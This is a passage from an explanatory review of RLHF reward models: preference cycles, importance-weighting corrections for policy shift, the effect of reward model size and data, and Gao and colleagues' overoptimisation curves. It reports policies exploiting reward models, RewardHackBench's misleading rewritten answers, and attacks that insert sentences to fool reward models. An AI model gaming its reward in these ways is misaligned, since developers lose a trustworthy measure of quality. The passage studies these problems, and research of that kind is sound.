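One reply is to drop scores and train a network to predict the winner of each pair directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, two policies compete to produce responses that the network predicts will beat the other's. In the A, B, C cycle, the solution is to write each response a third of the time. With unlimited data on every pair, this solution doesn't depend on how often each pair was compared, because the pairwise model can express the cycle and is therefore well-specified. In the example with 60% and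 40% of labellers, the solution is always to write A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other responses. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when this condition holds.

However, a pairwise model has more to learn. Scores can predict how A compares with C from how each compares with B, but a model that allows any pattern of preferences can't. For ten responses, it has to learn 45 probabilities instead of nine score differences, so it may avoid misspecification but lack the data to estimate them all well. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) proposes a compromise that keeps the scores but adds a separate cyclic part.

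Another reply is to model the differences between labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. On the combined data, one version gave the harmful answer a higher average score for 32.1% of jailbreaks. When they instead ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, which penalises answers that labellers might disagree about, the rate fell to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

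Pairwise choices limit this approach. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that comparisons of two responses can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, if half of labellers rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because the divided labellers would never put B first.

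A third reply is that a correct ranking is enough, even if the probabilities are wrong. Best-of-N, for example, uses only the order of the scores. This argument works for some kinds of misfit. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, no scores can reproduce those probabilities, but the fitted ranking is A, B, C however often each pair is compared. The argument fails when majority preferences form a cycle, because Liu, Long and colleagues prove that no scores can then agree with every majority. It can also fail when a correct ranking exists, as in Xing's example. And reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

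Dong and colleagues mention a more favourable result, that RLHF respects majorities if each pair has only one labeller, as is common in practice. The majority on each pair is then that labeller's choice, which most other people might disagree with. Dong and colleagues also report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) finds weights for the Bradley-Terry loss that make the fit respect majorities. When majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, so the weights can only determine which majorities the fit contradicts.

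## Does correcting for the shift help without new data?

Reweighting the old comparisons towards the new policy adds no labels. It should therefore help if misspecification causes the harm, but not if the comparisons lack the information the reward model needs.

Ackermann and colleagues corrected for the shift when training language models and got much better policies. But they also changed other parts of the training, and those changes seem to account for most of the improvement.

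### Off-policy correction

Ackermann and colleagues apply the classical result to each policy update. Let θ_old be the parameters of the projection under the starting policy, θ_new those of the projection under the current policy, and L_new the expected loss on the current policy's responses. By definition,

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

If the reward model class does not contain the human reward, the two sides are guaranteed to be equal only before the first policy update. After that, the reward model generally moves the policy in a wrong direction, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

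The remedy is to weight each old comparison by its density ratio,

w = [π(winner) · π(loser)] / [π₀(winner) · π₀(loser)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest loss in the class by at most

4W · R_n + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_n measures how well the class can fit random labels on n comparisons. Both terms typically shrink like 1/√n, so if W grows tenfold, the developer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound doesn't limit how bad the best member of the class can be.

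In principle, the developer should refit the reward model after every policy update. To save computation, Ackermann and colleagues refit it only after the policy has trained on 100,000 of its own responses, and repeat this for two or three rounds. At each refit, they make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near that policy. They also reset the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts the expected score during reinforcement learning.

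### Results

In the researchers' simplest test, which involves no language model, the policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a wavy function of the point's two coordinates. The reward model has a single hidden layer of four units, too small to fit that function. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. When the researchers refitted the reward model every 200,000 samples with the full density ratios, it became more accurate around the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

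The misspecification view predicts this when the model class is clearly too small and the old data cover most of the square. Weighting should matter little with a much larger reward network, so testing one would have made a useful comparison, but the paper reports only the four-unit network.

In the language model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs of responses from the starting policy and judged the results. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the reference response in the data set. In the last row, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, did both the labelling and the judging instead. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

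| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B, GPT-4.1 nano labels | 57.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

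The full method performs best in every row, although the gains on the chatbot task are small. Only the first row is an average of several runs (three, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points). In a separate run, a fourth and fifth round raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4% and then 74.9%, so the gains seem to level off.

If misspecification causes the harm, the correction should help less as the reward model grows, but the table doesn't show whether it does. The gain was largest, at 28 points, with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model, but ordinary training did unusually badly there, worse than with the 1-billion-parameter reward model. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 1-billion-parameter reward model to save memory, so that row doesn't test a larger reward model.

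### Where the gain comes from

Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of their changes separately, with one run each on summaries with Pythia 1B.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| With resets only | 60.0% |
| With a moving KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference gains 7.9 points with no change to the reward model. The full method adds 1.1 points to that after two rounds and 4.2 after three. That last difference is weak evidence because it compares single runs, and repeated runs vary by two or three points. The moving reference lets the policy drift further from its starting point, but that may not be its only effect, because weakening the penalty in ordinary training helped less.

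The remaining gain may not come from the weights, which are almost uniform. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raise each density ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into a weight of about 1.1. In their main experiments they also cap the ratio at 10 before taking the power, so no weight exceeds 1.0023. A comparison that has become e^100 times less probable still gets a weight of 0.905.

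They justify the power of 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in their chatbot data, where responses have 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens uses a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, so their weights are flatter than a geometric mean would make them.

In the earlier example with three inputs, full weighting cut the error in use from 0.488 to 0.189, but raising the same weights to the power 0.001 cut it only to 0.487. Ratios between whole texts are far larger than in that example, so the weights in the language model case vary more, but still by only several per cent.

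A test of different powers gives little sign that the weights matter. These runs used two rounds and no cap, and ordinary training reached 64.4%.

| Power | Weight for a ratio of e^100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

As the weights get stronger, the win rate goes down, up and down again, and the weakest weights do as well as any. If the weights were correcting a large error, the win rate should rise with their strength until variance outweighed the benefit.

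Ackermann and colleagues do not report a comparison run with a power of zero, in either the main text or the appendices. Such a run would refit the reward model with uniform weights while keeping the moving reference and the resets. Refitting could help by itself if the new reward model starts from different random values or sees the data in a different order. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data make partly different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit one may lose some of that advantage when another replaces it.

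Refitting doesn't always help. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method in which the policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and the reward model is refitted to prefer those from the largest group with the same meaning. These synthetic labels add no human or gold judgement. The average win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

The language model results therefore support the procedure as a whole, but they provide little evidence about misspecification. The test in the square is better evidence for the theory because it used the full weights, but its reward model was deliberately tiny.

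### Why weights may do nothing in a deep network

Nearly uniform weights might be sensible if very unequal weights have little effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labelled as dogs no longer depended clearly on them. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%).

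The effect also disappeared when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network was large enough to fit the wrong labels too. When a model fits every training example, it makes no trade-offs between examples that reweighting could change.

The logistic loss also limits the effect of weighting when winners lead by large margins. At a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by 100 has the same effect as reducing the lead by 4.6, since e^4.6 is about 100. That matters when typical leads are 1 or 2, but not when training has pushed them to 50. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear classifiers that if some classifier fits all the labels, the weights change how fast training approaches its limit but not the limit itself. If no classifier fits all the labels, the weights still affect the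 fit on the part of the data that can't be separated.

Researchers have since disagreed about how general the problem is. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the loss function. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m is the lead, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the lead by 100. This holds however large the lead is, so the weight's influence never fades. On image data, classifiers trained with their loss were as much as 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual loss and the same kind of reweighting.

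Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that changing the loss is not always enough. They study squared error in linear models with more parameters than examples, and in very wide networks. In the linear case, every training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the labels, so weighted and unweighted training end with the same parameters. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

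Most of these experiments weight examples by class, but a reward model needs weights that depend on the responses. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) includes a small test under covariate shift and finds little difference between weighted and unweighted training, though it suggests the data may have been unsuitable.

Developers may stop training a reward model before the importance weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

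Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the early effect in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but didn't separate the two rare ones until around step 183. With a re-weighted loss, the network learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, ordinary and re-weighted training eventually reach the same fit.

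This makes reweighting a less reliable test for misspecification. Weighting could help even a reward model that can express the true score, if its old comparisons include a few responses like those the new policy writes and training stops early, because the model would learn about those rare responses sooner. Conversely, weighting might have no effect on a large network that has memorised a limited set of labels, even though the network couldn't match the true score on unlimited data.

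Learned features might still give better weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes density ratios from a network's learned features instead of the raw inputs, and reports that this method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six data sets. For reward models, this could avoid the enormous ratios between whole texts, provided that the features keep everything that affects quality. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the shift as a weighting that grows exponentially with reward and studies how the shift affects the features a network learns, which analyses with fixed features leave out.

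### Adding information

Labelling the current policy's outputs adds information that reweighting old data can't. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected 1,000 new comparisons in each of four rounds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, while the proxy reward models had only 70 or 160 million. In each round, they trained a new proxy from the same base model.

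Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round. For most variants the gains became smaller after three rounds, and every variant still showed a little overoptimisation after four. The small proxies could explain this. So could missing data, because the policy moves again after each round of labelling and 1,000 comparisons are few.

Their comparison of ways to use the data is more informative. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest comparisons. If the proxies' limited size were the main problem, adding old comparisons should make them fit the current policy's responses less well. The better results with the larger, mixed data set therefore suggest that the proxies were short of data. But old comparisons may also help because some variants restart the policy from its original state in each round,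 so during training it again produces responses like those in the old comparisons.

Unlabelled responses are cheaper than labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled text from another, the target domain. A second output, called a critic, learns to use the network's internal features to tell the two domains apart. Training adjusts those features to make the domains harder to distinguish while still fitting the labelled comparisons. The last column of the table shows the same model's results with labels from the target domain.

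| Transfer | Source labels only | With unlabelled target text | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean to noisy text (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full data set (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Unlabelled text closes the whole gap between languages but only about a seventh of the gap for essays. This fits the missing-data view. A translated answer is good for the same reasons as the original, so the English labels already contain most of the information needed. Judging a long essay depends on qualities, such as structure, that short arguments may never show.

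Wu and Choudhury prove a bound like the earlier one for classifiers, but with only two terms, the source error and a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. A small distance can help only if similar responses deserve similar judgements. An optimised policy can break this condition by learning to write false answers that resemble good ones. Training that makes false and good answers look even more alike would then help the false ones score well.

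*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activations as it processes a response. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The hidden states for overoptimised responses differed visibly from those for normal ones, so they can help detect exploitation. But hidden states are evidence about the policy rather than about what people prefer, so a developer still has to judge whether an unusual response is bad or just new.

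### An experiment that could decide

In a more decisive test, a developer would optimise a policy until the reward model's scores become unreliable, then freeze the policy and collect many gold labels on pairs of its responses. The developer would then refit the same reward model architecture on these labels and check whether the error remains as the number of labels grows. The policy must stay frozen because further optimisation would create a new shift.

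If the error levels off well above zero, the architecture can't express the gold score on those responses, or its training procedure can't find the right parameters. A larger reward model might then help. If the error disappears, the architecture can fit the new responses, but the cause of the original failure is still unclear, because new comparisons can fix both missing data and some kinds of misspecification.

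A second refit, on plentiful comparisons from both policies, would distinguish these cases. In the example with three inputs, a straight line fitted to either distribution has an error of 0.189 on that distribution. A line fitted equally to both has an error of 0.248 on each, because the best line differs between them. A quadratic has no error on either. The same comparison for reward models could have three results.

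| Refit on the new policy's responses | Refit on both policies' responses | Likely cause of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Error remains | Error remains | The architecture or its training can't fit the new responses |
| Error disappears | Error returns on one or both sets | The architecture can't fit both sets at once |
| Error disappears | Error stays near zero on both sets | The old comparisons didn't identify the right scores |

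Importance weighting should help substantially in the second case. In the third it can at most speed up learning.

With human labellers, the loss would never reach zero, so the developer would need repeated labels on some pairs to estimate how much of the loss comes from disagreement. Any remaining error could also mean that no scores fit the preferences. Gold labels avoid both problems and take little compute. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on their comparisons in 42 minutes on eight graphics processors, so a developer could run both refits, and the missing test with uniform weights, in a day.

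## Do larger reward models judge unfamiliar responses better?

If the limits of the model class cause the harm, larger reward models should predict preferences better on responses unlike those in their training data. The simplest check is to train reward models of several sizes and test them on the same fixed comparisons. This test doesn't involve optimising a policy, so it measures only how well a reward model judges existing responses. Larger models mostly do better, but the gain depends heavily on the kind of judgement, and better training data often help as much.

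### Forum votes and three kinds of test

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports one of the largest experiments. The team built about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, by pairing answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. They used these to train Bradley-Terry reward models from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained every size with the same settings, for one pass through the comparisons.

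The 12 test sets came from other sources. The table shows what happened to the loss on them as the training data increased.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Reject polished answers that are wrong, incomplete or off topic | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective (6 sets) | Prefer correct answers in mathematics, code, science and instruction following | Did not improve on any set | Fell slightly on two sets, rose on harder ones | Fell on all sets |
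| Subjective (3 sets) | Agree with Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Did not fall | Did not fall | Did not fall |

On the tests where the loss fell, it followed a power law in the number of training comparisons. Larger models improved on more of the tests, but three model sizes are too few to establish a power law in size.

The objective sets are the best evidence here for the misspecification view. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's loss rose with more training while the 72B model's fell. A misspecified model's loss can rise like this as the model converges to the best fit for forum answers. However, training also tends to widen the gaps between scores, which raises the loss on misjudged pairs even if no ranking changes.

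### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward model and the test annotators weigh style differently. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Most of the later improvement was on pairs won by the shorter answer. With more data and more parameters, the scores depended less on length and formatting. If test annotators like long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that has stopped favouring such answers will agree with them less often.

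To test this, Wang and colleagues corrected each difference in scores for style, using the two answers' lengths and their numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases, with weights fitted to the test labels. The correction changed the results little on the set with trained annotators but a lot on the other two. The 72B and 7B models had been nearly level overall before the correction, but the 72B model was ahead after it, though not on the GPT-4 labels. Style therefore seems to have hidden a benefit of size. More training data still brought no improvement, which they don't explain.

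The rival explanation is that annotators disagree. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, no reward model of any size can exceed 70% accuracy or achieve an expected loss below 0.61. When five annotators compared pairs of generated videos in *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), their raw agreement was only 55%. The reported statistics imply that chance alone would produce about 30% agreement.

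Disagreement among annotators can flatten a loss curve, but it can make the curve rise only if the reward model also becomes overconfident. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the reward model scores the majority's choice 0.85 higher than the other response. If it scores that choice 3 higher, the loss is 0.95, which is worse than guessing. The style analysis accounts for overconfidence by rescaling the scores.

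Disagreement also doesn't seem to have capped accuracy on the Chatbot Arena set. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5 models, without the forum stage, on three public preference data sets. The table gives these models' accuracy with the style correction. MMLU-Pro is a set of knowledge questions with known answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena, 7B | Chatbot Arena, 72B | MMLU-Pro, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 72B |
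|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

The larger model did better on human preferences in every row, but only by 1.4 to 2 points. Using the largest data set instead of the smallest added about 3 points at either model size. The larger model led by 7 to 11 points on knowledge questions, as one would expect if it had learned more facts in pretraining. But on a test of harmlessness, the 72B model scored lower than the 7B model with all three data sets.

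### The same comparisons at different sizes

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to varying only size. They trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million comparisons. Language models had labelled or filtered most of these comparisons, guided by human-checked examples. The table shows the accuracy of the reward models built on Qwen3 language models.

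| Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Chatbot Arena preferences | Verifiable correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

Accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences rose with each increase in model size, unlike in the forum experiment, so results on subjective tests don't always stay flat. The average gain per doubling of size shrank from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs, showed no steady trend. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports similarly shrinking gains for reward models trained to judge code, which scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on a general benchmark at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

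Better data can make up for a large difference in size. The 0.6B model had a higher average than the same group's earlier 8B model (69.1), and the 1.7B model had a higher average than the best 70B reward model in the comparison (73.8). In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) found something similar on a test of varied preferences, where each prompt calls for a particular style and the reward model must pick the response that has it. They tested 24 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and the 8B model from the table above was the most accurate on pairs, at 70%.

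The training method matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model to reason in writing before choosing the better of two stories. It agreed with a gold model's labels 64.7% of the time when trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% when trained by reinforcement learning. They also caution that models in one family may differ in more than size.

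Increasing model size within a family does not always help much. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compared a 3B reward model with a smaller one of the same family and generation. The larger model memorised slightly more of its training data but was little better on unseen examples.

### Images and videos

Reward models for generated images show a less regular pattern. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to decide which of two images better matches a prompt. They used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score, and tested the models on 2,500 held-out pairs from the training source and more than 4,000 pairs from public benchmarks.

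| Parameters | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% |

On familiar pairs, accuracy fell by 4 points between 2B and 4B. The sampling error of each figure is about 1 point, so chance in the choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain the drop. On unfamiliar pairs, accuracy never fell, but three quarters of the total gain came from the last increase in model size, so a study that stopped at 8B would have found little benefit from size.

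Lian and colleagues trained their video reward models on videos from in-house models and tested them on videos from other companies' generators, a shift much like the one a new policy creates. The margin in the table is the average score of acceptable videos minus the average score of unacceptable ones.

| Parameters | Physical realism, accuracy | Margin | Match to the prompt, accuracy | Margin |
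|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.7% | 2.95 | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| 8B | 81.4% | 5.51 | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| 14B | 81.7% | 5.19 | 65.3% | 0.71 |

As model size increased from 1B to 14B parameters, accuracy rose by 4.1 and 6.8 points on these unfamiliar videos, compared with 2.3 and 1.4 points on familiar ones. Under the misspecification view, size should help more after a distribution shift, but better pretraining could have the same effect.

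Most of the improvement came at sizes up to 8B. Lian and colleagues suggest that the 14B model had too little data for its size, and they read its smaller margins as a sign of overfitting. The margins are weak evidence of overfitting, because smaller ones may only mean that the model was less overconfident. A 5-point margin corresponds to a 99% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, but the 14B model was right about realism only 82% of the time.

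### Responses written to mislead

Tests made of misleading responses resemble an optimised policy's writing more closely than ordinary tests do. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, RewardHackBench. For questions on law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote sound answers to add one flaw to each, such as invented authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The test also includes general questions from an existing data set. The table shows how often each of eight reward models preferred the sound answer on 967 test pairs.

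| Reward model | Parameters | Prefers the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8B | 71.8% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

The 20B model scored lower than two much smaller ones. The models also differ in their training data, so this doesn't show that size is useless. The two 3B models both start from Llama 3.2, but their scores are almost 9 points apart. The gap between the two InternLM2 models is only slightly larger, at 10 points, though one is eleven times the size of the other.

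Of the two InternLM2 models, the larger did better on broken reasoning, flattery of the user, off-topic answers and polished but flawed writing. It did slightly worse on answers that cite fake or unsupported authority, at 84% compared with 90% for the smaller model, a difference of only 12 pairs.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison because it attacked the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which share their preference data. Attacks that insert sentences into a text succeeded more often against larger models, and the 3B model was generally the most robust. The 8B model is the most accurate of the three on ordinary benchmarks, so higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee resistance to responses tailored to the reward model.

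### What a falling loss can prove

A smooth curve can also describe the wrong quantity. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, a method that first trains a reward model to recognise which language model wrote a response. Given a reference response, it should give a higher score to another response from the same language model than to one from a different model. They trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss as

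L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a twentyfold increase in size cuts the loss by 12%. But the loss measures how well the reward model tells language models apart, not how well it predicts what people prefer. Human rankings enter only in a later stage of training. After that stage, the 1.8B and 7B versions had similar accuracy on preference tests.

For a loss that does measure preferences, a common summary is

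L(N, D) ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training comparisons and the other letters are constants to fit. E is the floor, which neither more parameters nor more data of the same kind can lower. A/N^α is the size term and B/D^β is the data term.

POLAR's formula puts no floor on the error rate, so it implies that a large enough network would make no errors. That can't be right if two language models sometimes write indistinguishable responses. Over a limited range of sizes, though, a floor is hard to detect. The average error rates of the four Qwen3 reward models were 29.1%, 24.8%, 22.2% and 20.7%. A power law with no floor that matches the smallest and largest models misses the middle two by about half a point. With a floor of 15%, the curve comes within 0.1 points of all four. A half-point difference could easily come from variation between random seeds, which had a standard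 deviation of 0.8 points in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test. Yet accuracy could eventually approach 100% if there is no floor, but would stop at 85% if the floor is 15%.

Varying model size and the amount of data separately gives a better estimate of the floor. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models that simulate particle collisions, did this and got the same floor from both sets of experiments, although the fit for data depended heavily on one point.

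#### The size term

The size term may reflect more than approximation error, because larger language models also start with better features from pretraining and so may need fewer comparisons to learn the same preferences. In language modelling, larger models reach a given loss with fewer training tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

A numerical example separates the two effects. With plentiful data, fitting p parameters to n comparisons adds about p/(2n) to a well-specified model's expected log loss. Suppose a large network can express the true score with 100 weights on its features. One small network can also express it, but needs 2,000 weights because its features are less suitable. Another small network has 100 weights but misses an aspect of quality, which adds 0.0475 to its loss however many comparisons the developer collects. The table shows each network's loss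 above the floor.

| Comparisons | Large network | Small network with worse features | Small network that can't express the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 200,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0050 | 0.0478 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0475 |

With 20,000 comparisons, the two small networks look identical, and a plot of loss against size would show the same benefit from using the large network instead of either one. As the number of comparisons grows, only the first small network catches up with the large one.

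In the forum experiment, the 72B model kept improving on objective tests with more data and the smaller models did not, so the gap grew. This suggests that the smaller models have a real limit, rather than just needing more comparisons of the same kind. But votes on forum answers may contain little information about the science questions in the tests. The 72B model may do better because it learned the relevant facts in pretraining, while a 7B model might need labels on the science questions themselves, so the problem could again be missing data.

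The data term has a similar weakness, because it treats all comparisons as equally useful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both model size and data size, with some irregularities. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four data sets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. Using more of a data set usually didn't improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it on a general benchmark outside the training distribution. The formula can't describe that result, because B/D^β always falls as the data set grows.

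#### The floor

The floor on the loss comes from both disagreement between labellers and preferences that no scores can reproduce. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 73% of the time each, the loss can't fall below 0.693. Of this, 0.583 comes from disagreement and 0.110 from the preferences that scores can't reproduce. If labellers were instead indifferent between all three responses, the floor would also be 0.693, but all of it would come from disagreement. A curve of loss against model size would look the same in both cases.

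When the test set comes from another source, the floor can also include a lasting disagreement between the preferences in the training data and those of the test annotators, such as the one over style.

Repeated labels on the same pairs would show whether people split 73 to 27 or 50 to 50. Training a large pairwise model could also reveal misfit, since it could reach a loss of 0.583 on the cycle, while a model that scores each response separately would stay at 0.693. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a mixture of benchmarks. Models that output a single score gained little even at 70B, while generative models, which write out a judgement, improved substantially between 7B and 32B. Preference misfit could produce this pattern, but so could the generative models' ability to reason about an answer before judging it.

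## Does size or data limit what optimisation can gain?

Researchers directly measure how much a policy can gain from a reward model by optimising policies against reward models that differ in size or training data, because accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't show this. Larger reward models and more training data usually allow larger gains, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit of size comes from a richer model class.

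### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to track true quality during optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that the average gold score, set to zero at the start, follows two simple curves:

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes the strength of overoptimisation. Their values depend on the method, the reward model and its data. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs with N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). It correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

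The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is bd. The table uses invented constants, with a = 1 throughout, to show how sensitive the peak is to b.

| Method | b | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
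| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 106 | 3.09 |

Reducing b by a quarter raises the peak by a third for best-of-N and by almost three quarters for reinforcement learning. In the actual experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

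The curves are averages, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, but among 100 it scored an answer about a tornado highest. It gave the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado answer and 0.48 for the sponge.

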